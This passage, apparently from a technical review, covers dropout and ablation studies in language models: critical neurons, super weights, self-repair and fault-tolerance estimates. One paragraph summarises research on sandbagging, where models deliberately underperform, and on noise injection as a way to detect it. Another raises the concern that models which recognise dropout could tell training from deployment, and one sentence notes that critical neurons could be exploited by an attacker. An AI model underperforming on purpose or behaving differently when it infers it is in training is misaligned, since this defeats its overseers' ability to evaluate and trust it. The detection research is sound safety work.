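The study still supports the narrower claim that, on the items these small models could answer, a dropout rate of 0.1 barely changed average accuracy, while a rate of 0.6 removed most of their advantage over guessing. A rate of 0.1 is typical for training transformers, so this resembles what Morcos and colleagues found in digit classifiers trained with dropout, which lost little accuracy until the removal rate exceeded the training rate. The result also supports Caiado and Hahsler's advice to compare a model's accuracy with dropout on and off before using Monte Carlo dropout.

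Comparing memory with reasoning would require items of both types that the intact model answers correctly about equally often, say 80% of the time. Testing dropout rates between 0.1 and 0.6 would also help, because most of the decline fell between those two rates.

### Larger models

Studies of larger models have mostly used dropout for other purposes. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, used it to estimate the probability that a model's answer to a mathematics problem was right. They tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model first wrote its reasoning and answer with dropout off. The researchers then kept that text fixed, switched dropout on, and recomputed the probabilities of the answer's tokens several times.

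Their measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the separate passes. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose one pass gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each pass has an entropy of 0.33. The disagreement, calculated from the unrounded entropies, is 0.37. If both passes had given 0.5 and 0.5, the disagreement would have been zero, because both would be unsure in the same way.

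The method helped most on hard problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 35% of the problems in a difficult set, but the probabilities of its answer tokens implied far higher confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.62 with those probabilities and 0.15 with the dropout measure. On an easier set, averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in the original response did better than dropout, with a gap of 0.05 compared with 0.15.

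Dropout never changed the answer that Ma and colleagues scored, so these results do not test tolerance to damage. The researchers also chose a separate dropout rate for each combination of model and dataset, so the models were not all tested at the same rate.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested how dropout affects accuracy in eight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences on different topics, applied dropout in every layer while it processed one of them, and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. Accuracy stayed at 95% or more up to dropout rates between 0.46 and 0.86, depending on the model.

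The model looks much more robust here than the small models did, but the tests are very different. Dropout affected only one sentence, so the model could often have found the answer by elimination from the intact one. The question was also so easy that substantial damage might not have caused errors (a ceiling effect), whereas the reasoning items had a floor effect.

Measuring only accuracy can also miss important changes in behaviour. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added random noise to the activations of several open-weight models. The rate of harmful outputs rose by up to 27%, while the models' step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact.

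### Models that can identify the damage

The comprehension question was a control in Fornasiere and colleagues' main experiment, which tested whether models can report dropout in their own activations. While the model processed a target sentence, the researchers either set randomly chosen values in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks to zero or added random noise to those outputs. They kept the words of the prompt the same. They ran at least 1,000 trials per experiment and took the most likely next token as the model's answer.

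In the first task, the model was given two sentences and had to identify which one the researchers had disturbed. Accuracy was 50% or lower without disturbance. It rose to around 80% or more in every model once the dropout or noise was strong enough, and most models reached 100%. The models were not just picking the disturbed sentence whatever the question, because that would have scored only 50% on the comprehension question. For most models, the results also contradicted the idea that disturbed sentences merely seem less probable.

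The second task used one sentence and asked whether the researchers had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings that left comprehension intact, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. Llama3.1-8B, Gemma4-31B and Olmo3.1-32B did worse. When the researchers instead asked a question whose answer was clearly "no", such as whether an English sentence was in French, the disturbance rarely produced a "yes".

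Telling dropout from noise was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate on both dropout and noise trials as the strength increased, but Qwen3-32B still answered "dropout" almost every time. It was right on 99.0% of the dropout trials at the highest rate but only 14.5% of the strongest noise trials, an average of 57%. With the labels "masking" and "jitter", which it initially chose about equally often, it identified noise correctly 86.7% of the time. None of 50 control pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. With several labelled examples in the prompt, three models averaged over 75%.

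Locating a disturbance may require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a large constant vector to the activations of one sentence out of nine in OLMo 3 32B. They trained a linear classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. By the end of pretraining, the model's answers were right 89.6% of the time.

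The same classifier scored 37.2% on a network with random, untrained weights. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the location is easy to read from the activations, so a correct report of it does not show that a model can inspect its computation more generally. They added vectors instead of applying dropout. Fornasiere and colleagues also expect that a simple classifier could easily distinguish dropout from noise, but they cannot explain how a model connects the difference to the right words.

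These findings complicate the use of accuracy to measure lost ability in removal tests. If a model's output also depends on whether its activations look disturbed, accuracy may fall partly because the model is responding to the disturbance. For example, it might comment on the disturbance or answer more cautiously even though it could still solve the problem.

So far, this error in dropout tests is possible but has not been demonstrated. In the experiments on recognising dropout, the prompts asked the models about the disturbance, so the results do not show that models behave differently when nobody asks. Models also have difficulty locating dropout at low rates. At a rate of 0.1 applied to one sentence, accuracy had moved away from chance in only two of the eight models. Dropout applied to the whole prompt might be easier or harder to recognise, since it disturbs more activations but leaves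 no normal ones for comparison. Experimenters could check for a response by reading models' free-form answers instead of recording only "true" or "false".

Fornasiere and colleagues are more concerned about training. If developers use dropout only in training, a model that recognises it could tell training from ordinary use and behave differently in each. According to the models' documentation, none of the eight was trained with dropout or noise, so it is not known whether such training would make recognition easier.

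Damaging a model can raise its accuracy if it is deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to models' weights, expecting it to disrupt the underperformance before the underlying ability. In one test, Mistral Large scored 66.6% on 30 problems after reading that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Two noisy versions scored 100%. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried the method on models trained to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The best noisy version improved accuracy by an average of 9.4% on tasks where the models were underperforming and 3.8% on tasks where they were not. Taylor and colleagues judged the method unreliable because it could not distinguish a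 model that was deliberately underperforming from one that had not been prompted or trained to do its best.

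## Random removal compared with targeted removal

A flat removal curve means that a network keeps working under most random masks, but it may still fail completely when it loses one particular small set of units. Targeted removal looks for such sets by choosing units according to a measure of importance.

### The chance of hitting a critical set

A two-way classifier with thousands of units might always be right unless four particular units are all removed, in which case it guesses. If the experimenter removes each unit independently with probability p, a mask removes all k critical units with probability pᵏ. For k = 4 and p = 0.1, that is one mask in 10,000. The chance that at least one of n masks removes all the critical units is 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ, or about 1% for 100 masks.

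At a removal rate of 0.1, the size of the critical set makes an enormous difference:

| Units that must all be missing | Share of masks that cause failure | Chance of a failure in 100 masks | Masks needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99.997% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

A single indispensable unit is easy to detect, but 100 masks will almost always miss a set of four.

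The rare failures also hardly affect the removal curve. The classifier's expected accuracy is 1 − 0.5p⁴, which is 0.99995 at p = 0.1 and 0.97 at p = 0.5. The area under its curve is 0.9, or 0.8 after correction for chance. This is higher than the 0.75 for Network A in the ten-unit example, which still works after losing any seven of its ten units. The area is an average over masks, so it can be higher for the network that is easier to break deliberately.

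Removing half of the units would raise the chance of removing all four to one in 16, so at least one of 100 random masks would almost certainly remove them all. But in most trained networks, losing half of the units does so much other damage that a failure caused by losing those four would not stand out.

### What a run without failures rules out

An experimenter might define failure in advance as accuracy below 60%, run n independent masks and see no failures. If a proportion q of all masks cause failure, the probability of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which that probability is 5%:

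n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the limit is about 3/n. If 100 masks produce no failures, that is evidence that at most about 3% of masks cause one. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 masks without a failure.

The limit applies only to masks drawn in the same way, with the same type of unit, removal rate and replacement value, and only if all test items in a run share a mask. Masks that remove units independently are a poor model of a physical fault that disables neighbouring neurons together.

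A limit on how many random masks cause failure doesn't show how harmful the worst mask is. In the four-unit example, the true failure rate of 0.01% is well below the 3% limit, but an attacker who knows the four units can cause a failure every time by removing them. A run without failures does limit how common critical sets can be. At p = 0.1, about 300 separate sets of four would cause failures in 3% of masks, so 100 masks without a failure are evidence against many hundreds of such sets, but not evidence against a single set.

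### Three neurons in a model of 72 billion parameters

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons in 21 language models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fed each model one 30-token text 100 times, adding random noise to the tokens' initial values each time, and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three and so on, until the model's perplexity on that text had risen at least tenfold.

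They measured the damage on a larger set of Wikipedia text. The Qwen and Llama models below are the instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
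| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The abstract combines two of these results and reads as if perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in the 72-billion-parameter model. That increase occurred in Gemma-7B. In Qwen2.5-72B, perplexity rose by a factor of about 2,200, a little over three orders of magnitude. The average loss per token rose from 2.3 to 10 in Qwen and from 2.3 to 50 in Gemma. Both models are useless after the removal, but Gemma also puts almost all of its probability on wrong tokens.

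Some models are much more fragile than others. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing 45 neurons raised perplexity only about fourteenfold, and a search for a hundredfold rise had not found one after 1,000 neurons.

Qin and colleagues also tested three models of about 70 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. After the removal, all three scored zero on every benchmark. One benchmark has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. A score of zero on that benchmark means the models had stopped giving readable answers.

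For comparison, the researchers removed up to 1,000 random neurons from each of the three large models and averaged the results of ten trials. Perplexity rose only gradually. The pᵏ calculation predicts this even for a very fragile model. Qwen2.5-72B has over 1.1 billion neurons by the paper's count, so the chance that a random 1,000 include all three critical ones is about 10⁻¹⁸.

That count seems to use an unusually broad definition of a neuron. The paper's figures imply about 125 million neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, whereas Li and Subramani count between 229,376 and 350,208 hidden feed-forward neurons in a group of models that includes that model. But even among three million neurons, the chance of a random 1,000 including all three would be about 4 in 100 billion. The ten random trials therefore give a fair measure of typical damage but can't test for a critical set.

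Targeted removal can also miss critical neurons. Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their activations and, separately, by the gradient of perplexity with respect to each neuron. Removing the top 1,000 under either ranking raised perplexity only modestly. When targeted removal does little damage, the reason may be a poor ranking.

Averaging over random trials can also hide severe damage. In each of 100 trials, Qin and colleagues removed 1,000 random neurons from one part of the feed-forward blocks in Llama-3.2-1B. They describe the model as stable, but its perplexity rose from 17.9 to an average of 112.8, with a standard deviation of 191.4. Since perplexity rarely falls when a model loses neurons, such a large spread means that some trials did far more damage than most. For example, the average and standard deviation would be about the same if one trial in five gave a perplexity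 of 500 and the rest gave 20. For another part of the feed-forward blocks, the paper reports identical perplexities for removing random neurons and removing the top-ranked ones, so at least one set of results must be a mistake.

### Harmless separately, fatal together

In two Llama models, Qin and colleagues removed every subset of the four critical neurons. The table gives the highest perplexity for each number of neurons removed.

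| Critical neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| Four | 1.59 million | 387,000 |

Removing three of the four neurons did much less damage than removing all four, although in the worst case it more than doubled the 3-billion-parameter model's perplexity. An experimenter who removed neurons one at a time would have judged each of the four unimportant.

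In another experiment, the researchers multiplied the activations of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B by different constants. The intact model had a perplexity of 5.54. Halving the activations raised it to 6.09, multiplying them by 0.3 raised it to 2,194, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.85 million. Reversing their sign raised it to only 25.8.

Multiplying the activations by 0.3 preserved their information about the input but ruined the model's performance. Lost information therefore cannot explain all of the damage. The model seems to depend on these activations being large, so setting them to zero would both remove information and give later layers abnormally small values. If the activations are also nearly constant across inputs, replacing them with their means might do little harm. Qin and colleagues only scaled the original activations, so they did not test this.

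The critical neurons were the same for any text of more than about ten tokens, in all five languages tested. They also stayed the same after fine-tuning. Seven neurons were critical in Llama-3.3-70B, and removing the same seven from the original Llama 3 base model raised its perplexity from 4.35 to 33 million. An attacker with a way to alter activations could therefore find such neurons in a public model and use them against private versions fine-tuned from it.

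### Super weights

Earlier work had found similar fragility in single weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that setting a single weight to zero can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to guessing. They called these weights "super weights".

A weight belongs to one connection between units, so removing it is a smaller change than removing a unit. The two findings may still have a common cause. Super weights, like most of the critical neurons, are in the last matrix of a feed-forward block, which produces the numbers that the block adds to the running sum. Yu and colleagues also report that the model can no longer generate text after super weights are removed. Qin and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the difference when they write that removing super weights only lowers accuracy, whereas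 removing critical neurons destroys language ability.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the published super weights to zero in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. In OLMo-1B, it rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on a four-option science test fell to 27%, close to chance. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose even more, from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. They took the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, so a model that can no longer write a sentence may still rank the four options well enough to pass.

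Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by size alone in five other models, and removing them had no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in every language model, but their evidence fits equally well with the weaker conclusion that size is a poor way to find critical weights. In the instruction-tuned version of one of the five, Llama-3.2-1B, Qin and colleagues found a set of four neurons whose removal breaks the model.

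In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest jumps in activation on all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried, so the weights' positions do not depend on the choice of text. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a very small group of pivotal experts, which are much larger parts of a model than single weights. Experts are feed-forward blocks in models that send each token through only a few of many such blocks.

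### Selected heads and random heads

Bair and colleagues compared removing selected attention heads with removing random ones in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Removing the five mathematics heads described earlier lowered accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems by 40.6 points. Removing five heads at random lowered it by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

They used random masks to find the important heads. For mathematics, they drew 100 masks, each removing about 2% of the heads, and measured accuracy on 100 problems under each one. They then fitted the equation

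yᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ + noise

where yᵢ is the accuracy under mask i, β₀ is the accuracy with no heads removed, Φᵢⱼ is 1 if mask i removes head j and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is the effect of removing head j. The fit includes a penalty on the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative effects are the selected ones.

Each head is missing from only about two of the 100 masks, so the method relies on very few heads having large effects. It worked about as well as testing every head separately. In one comparison, removing the heads it selected after 100 evaluations of the model lowered accuracy by 48.4 points, while removing those selected by separate tests, which took 1,024 evaluations, lowered it by 47.9. Choosing the five heads in sequence, with a new search after each removal, lowered accuracy by 55.4 points but required 5,120 evaluations.

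Random removal can therefore locate important units if the experimenter records which units each mask removed instead of only averaging the accuracies. But the equation assumes that effects add up, so it would miss a set like the four critical neurons, whose separate effects are almost zero. At a removal rate of 2%, only about one mask in six million would remove all four.

### Why a large drop needs two kinds of control

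Removing any part of a network can lower accuracy, so a drop alone does not show that the network relies especially on the selected units. The drop needs to be compared with the drop from removing random sets of the same size. In the experiment on mathematics, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by about 35 points more than removing five random heads.

One random set is not enough, because the damage varies from one random set to another. If the selected set is no different from a random one, the chance that it does more damage than all of m random sets is 1/(m + 1). With ten random sets, the lowest possible p-value is about 9%, and reaching 5% takes 19 sets. The experimenter should also measure the damage on items that were not used to select the units. Otherwise, the units may look important only because they happened to matter for the items used to select them.

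A fair random control matches the selected set in the types of units removed as well as their number. Li and Subramani drew random controls with the same number of attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the selected set. In Llama-3.2-3B, feed-forward blocks were about 4% of the components but made up as much as 41% of a selected set. A random set that ignored component type would have consisted almost entirely of heads, and removing it would probably have done less damage for that reason alone. The same concern applies to layers, because early layers are often more fragile than late ones.

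Comparing targeted removal with random removal doesn't show what the targeted units do. Bair and colleagues found a head near the start of Llama-3.1-8B whose removal lowered accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on general tests. After the removal, the model often just repeated a sentence. The head would easily pass a comparison with random heads, and an experimenter who tested only mathematics would call it a mathematics head. Testing the model on unrelated tasks makes it possible to tell general damage from the loss of one ability.

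Bair and colleagues excluded these "universal heads" before measuring the damage from removing the task-specific ones. Removing the five mathematics heads then lowered the average score on four general tests by only 1.0 point. The exclusion is sensible, but the damage to other tasks was low partly because of how they chose the heads.

Control tasks should also differ in format from the main task. In two smaller Llama models, removing one head reduced accuracy to about 25% on both MMLU and a test of hazardous knowledge, while performance on three other general tests held up. Both affected tests consist of factual questions with four options, so the head may be needed for that type of question, whatever the subject. A researcher who tested only hazardous knowledge might have concluded that the head stored that knowledge.

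### Whether the damage is specific to a task

Li and Subramani measured specificity directly in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each task, they selected the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They removed these units and measured how much accuracy on the task fell. The specificity gap is the difference between this fall and the average fall on the same task after removing the units selected for each of the other five tasks.

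| Units removed | Gap with the first selection method | Gap with the second selection method |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Feed-forward neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

For most tasks, removing the selected heads and blocks did more damage than removing a matched random set. But removing those selected for another task was nearly as harmful, which suggests that the selected heads and blocks were important for almost all tasks. Feed-forward neurons were much more task-specific, but the selected sets described each task poorly. On a typical example, they included only about 4% of the neurons that mattered.

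These results are compatible with those of Bair and colleagues, who removed only five heads, left the feed-forward blocks intact and excluded the universal heads. A few heads can be fairly specific even if a much larger set of components is not.

Han and colleagues found specialized neurons in six larger models, of 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Removing the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. These drops came from replacing the neurons' values with counterfactual ones. In the one model described earlier, using means or zeros instead gave drops several times smaller. The separation was clearest for language, where accuracy fell by 20.4 points within the domain and less than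 0.5 outside it. It was weaker for physical reasoning, at 16.0 and 4.1 points.

In this design, each domain's neurons serve as controls for the others. They are a stricter control than random neurons because they match the tested set in number and are also important for something. A random set in a large model consists mostly of neurons that matter little for any task, so removing almost any sensibly chosen set would do more damage.

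### Estimating fault tolerance from the weights

Testing every mask would be conclusive, but it is possible only in tiny networks. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) give the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that might lose 50 of them to radiation, which could happen in about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways. They tried instead to calculate the expected error from the weights alone.

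With one hidden layer, the calculation has three steps:

1. The output is the sum of wᵢyᵢ over the hidden neurons, where yᵢ is a neuron's activation and wᵢ is its weight. If a set of neurons fails and outputs zero, the output changes by the sum of their wᵢyᵢ.
2. If no activation exceeds C in size, each failed neuron changes the output by at most C|wᵢ|. Averaged over all sets of f neurons, the total change is at most f × C × w_av, where w_av is the average size of a weight.
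3. If the intact network's error is at most ε′ and the application can tolerate an error of ε, the average error stays within the limit as long as f ≤ (ε − ε′)/(C × w_av).

For the worst case, *When Neurons Fail* gives a corresponding result that uses the largest weight instead of the average. Suppose the margin ε − ε′ is 0.15, activations are at most 1, the average weight is 0.01 and the largest is 0.05. The network then tolerates 15 random failures on average, but is guaranteed to tolerate only three deliberately chosen ones. That bound is tight because the failed neurons might all have the largest weight and be fully active.

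In a network with several layers, each failure also disturbs the layers after it. El Mhamdi and colleagues multiply the error at each later layer by the number of surviving neurons, their average weight, and K, the steepest slope of the function each neuron applies. With 100 survivors, an average weight of 0.05 and K = 1, the estimated error grows fivefold per layer, or 125-fold over three layers. Positive and negative errors partly cancel in practice, so the true error may be far smaller.

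The estimate can also be too low, although the paper presents it as an upper bound. It averages each layer's weights separately, so it doesn't account for the same neuron having large weights on both sides. For example, a second hidden layer might have two neurons, one with a weight of 2 on every connection in and out, and the other with weights of 0. The average weight is then 1 on each side, so the formula gives an upper bound of 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 for the effect of losing a first-layer neuron with an activation of 1. The actual effect is 2 × 2 = 4, as long as the neuron with weights of 2 stays active.

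El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the estimate on very small networks because they needed to try every combination of failures. For a digit classifier with 48 hidden neurons, testing all combinations of up to five failures on 60,000 images took about two months. The measured error stayed below the estimate. Training with dropout lowered both, and the measured error fell further below the estimate at higher dropout rates. These networks had no attention or normalisation layers, and the tests measured error as the change in output, which may not change the chosen answer.

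In their 2019 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate the variance of the error as well as its mean. They prove that computing these exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every network, so they approximate. For neurons in one layer that fail independently with probability p, they use

mean ≈ p Σᵢ dᵢ and variance ≈ p Σᵢ dᵢ²

where dᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as neuron i begins to fail. Both take about as long to compute as running the network once.

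The variance depends on how widely the network spreads its computation. If the output is the average of 1,000 neurons, all at 1, and each is removed with probability 0.001, the error has a mean of −0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.001. If the output copies one of those neurons, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 0.032. In tests on small digit classifiers trained with ten different dropout rates, ranking the networks by estimated variance put 96% of pairs in the correct order of dropout rate.

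The approximation assumes that failures are rare (p at most about 0.001), that every layer has at least about 100 neurons, and that neighbouring neurons compute similar things. A dropout rate of 0.1 is at least 100 times too high. Language models with critical neurons also seem to violate the assumption of similar neighbours, since their thousands of other neurons cannot make up for the loss of three or four. The formulas also add up the effects of separate small failures, so they would underestimate the effect of removing all four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, where removing any one alone has almost no effect.

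## How networks compensate for removed parts

Removing any one of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B hardly changed its perplexity, but removing all four made the model fail. A small drop in performance after removing a unit therefore does not show that the network made no use of it. Another unit may have carried the same information all along, or later components may change their output because the unit is missing, which researchers call self-repair.

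Suppose a network chooses between two answers. The wrong answer always scores 0, and units A and B add to the right answer's score. If A and B are duplicates, each adds 1 on every input, so removing A lowers the score from 2 to 1 and the network still answers correctly. In a self-repairing network, A adds 1, while B sits in a later layer and adds max(0, 1 − 2a), where a is A's activation. B adds nothing while A is active, and adds 1 once the experimenter sets A to zero.

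Both networks stay 100% accurate without A. To tell them apart, the experimenter can remove A and freeze B at the value it had in the intact network. B still adds 1 if it is a duplicate of A, but if it is a backup, it adds 0 and the scores tie.

### Sharing credit between duplicates

In either network, removing one unit does not change accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 50 points because the output is then no better than a guess. Removing the units one at a time therefore gives each a measured effect of 0, which does not account for the 50-point drop.

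The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total among the units. Let V(S) be the network's accuracy when only the units in set S are present, and let n be the number of units. The value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S of the other units. This is the accuracy that unit i adds, averaged first over sets of the same size and then over sizes. Adding A to an empty network raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and adding it when B is already present changes nothing. A's value is the average of 50 and 0, or 25 points, and so is B's.

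Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the Shapley value to image classifiers. They chose it because it is the only way of dividing credit that gives nothing to a unit that never matters, treats interchangeable units equally, and, when several scores are added together, gives each unit the sum of its credits under those scores. Computing it exactly requires testing every subset of units, so they estimated it from random orderings. In each ordering, they removed units cumulatively, as Morcos and colleagues did for their curves, but also credited each unit with the drop in accuracy when it was removed. For the two duplicates, each ordering credits a given unit with either 0 or 50 points, so 100 orderings give a standard error of 2.5 points.

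Two shortcuts made the method practical for the 17,216 feature maps of Inception-v3. Ghorbani and Zou stopped each ordering once the network barely worked, and they kept sampling only maps that might still be in the top 100. Replacing the ten highest-valued maps with their means lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and replacing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random maps made no difference.

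Networks that produce their results in different ways can have the same Shapley values. Each unit gets 25 points in both the duplicate pair and the self-repairing pair, although B contributed nothing in the intact self-repairing network. Two units that each add a separate 25 points would also get 25 each. Readers can tell the three cases apart only if the experimenter also reports the results of the single removals and the freezing test.

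### Removing units in pairs

Removing units in pairs directly tests whether the damage equals the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, which reached an accuracy of 94.64%. Removing one neuron from the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, while removing any one of four others in that layer had little effect.

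They then removed pairs of neurons from that layer. The joint damage sometimes exceeded the sum of the separate effects, most strongly for neurons 4 and 16. With one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes only when both neurons were missing. Joint gains could also exceed the sum, as when removing neurons 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points separately.

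Meyes and colleagues interpret the extra damage from removing both neurons as a sign that the two represent the same features. Self-repair between them is impossible because neurons in the same layer receive no input from one another. But the extra damage can also occur when the neurons represent different features. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.5, and two neurons that detect quite different features each contribute 1 to that lead. Removing either neuron leaves a lead of 0.5, but removing both makes the answer wrong. Measuring the lead as well as the accuracy would distinguish this case from true duplication.

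Testing every pair takes little compute for 20 neurons, which form 190 pairs, but much more for 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776. Testing only pairs would also miss larger sets, such as the four critical neurons.

### Direct and total effects

Researchers can measure compensation more precisely in language models because each layer adds its output to a running sum. The model turns the final sum into logits, the scores it assigns to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. If researchers hold the final normalisation factor constant, they can calculate each layer's contribution to a logit separately.

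McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used this to compare two measures of a layer's importance:

- The *direct effect* is the change in the logit when the experimenter removes the layer but holds every other component at its intact value.
- The *total effect* is the change when the experimenter removes the layer and lets all later components run as usual.

In a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The prompts asked for facts, such as the sport a named athlete played, and the researchers removed a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

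When a layer was removed, later components compensated in two ways. In the examples shown, one later attention layer added much more to the logit of the model's preferred token than before, while other attention layers hardly changed. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that token's logit, lowered it less. For middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that had contributed 2 would lower the logit by only about 0.6. At layer 23, a linear fit on the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

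Removing a layer can also have a small total effect because later components were already cancelling its output before it was removed. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and f is the output of a later component. If f is always −x, then y is 0 whether or not x is present. If f is 0 when x is present and u when x is removed, then y is always u. Removing x has no effect on y in either case, but y carries information about u only in the second.

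Researchers who had earlier found backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout during training had produced them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout is not necessary for it, though it may still strengthen it. It is unclear why a model would develop protection against damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor models that can work without them.

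### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and questions about facts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead and used a broad sample of training text, up to a million tokens per model. They define

self-repair = (change in the logit of the correct token) − (change in the head's direct effect)

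If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit after the head was removed.

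One mechanism is the final normalisation, which divides the running sum by its size. If S is that size before the removal and S′ the size after it, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the sum so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% shrinkage offsets more than a third of the drop in the logit, without any other attention head or neuron compensating for the removed head.

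Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. This rough figure covers the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. Removing one head in Pythia-160M shrank the sum on 91% of these tokens when resampled values replaced its output, and on all of them when zeros did.

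In the other mechanism, called anti-erasure, a later neuron stops cancelling a signal. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can do much of the compensating. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the final-layer neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

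However, that neuron was chosen separately for each token, and the largest of 11,008 changes will tend to look large even if most of them are noise. Many other neurons changed slightly in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancelled out. The neurons involved also differed between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

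Rushing and Nanda also discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer treats the running sum as a provisional answer and reduces its remaining error. If one head fails to do a job, a later head capable of it can do it instead. Consistent with this hypothesis, they found some heads that do less when their own output is already in their input. But heads that perform basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to have replacements.

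### A reaction or a constant counterweight

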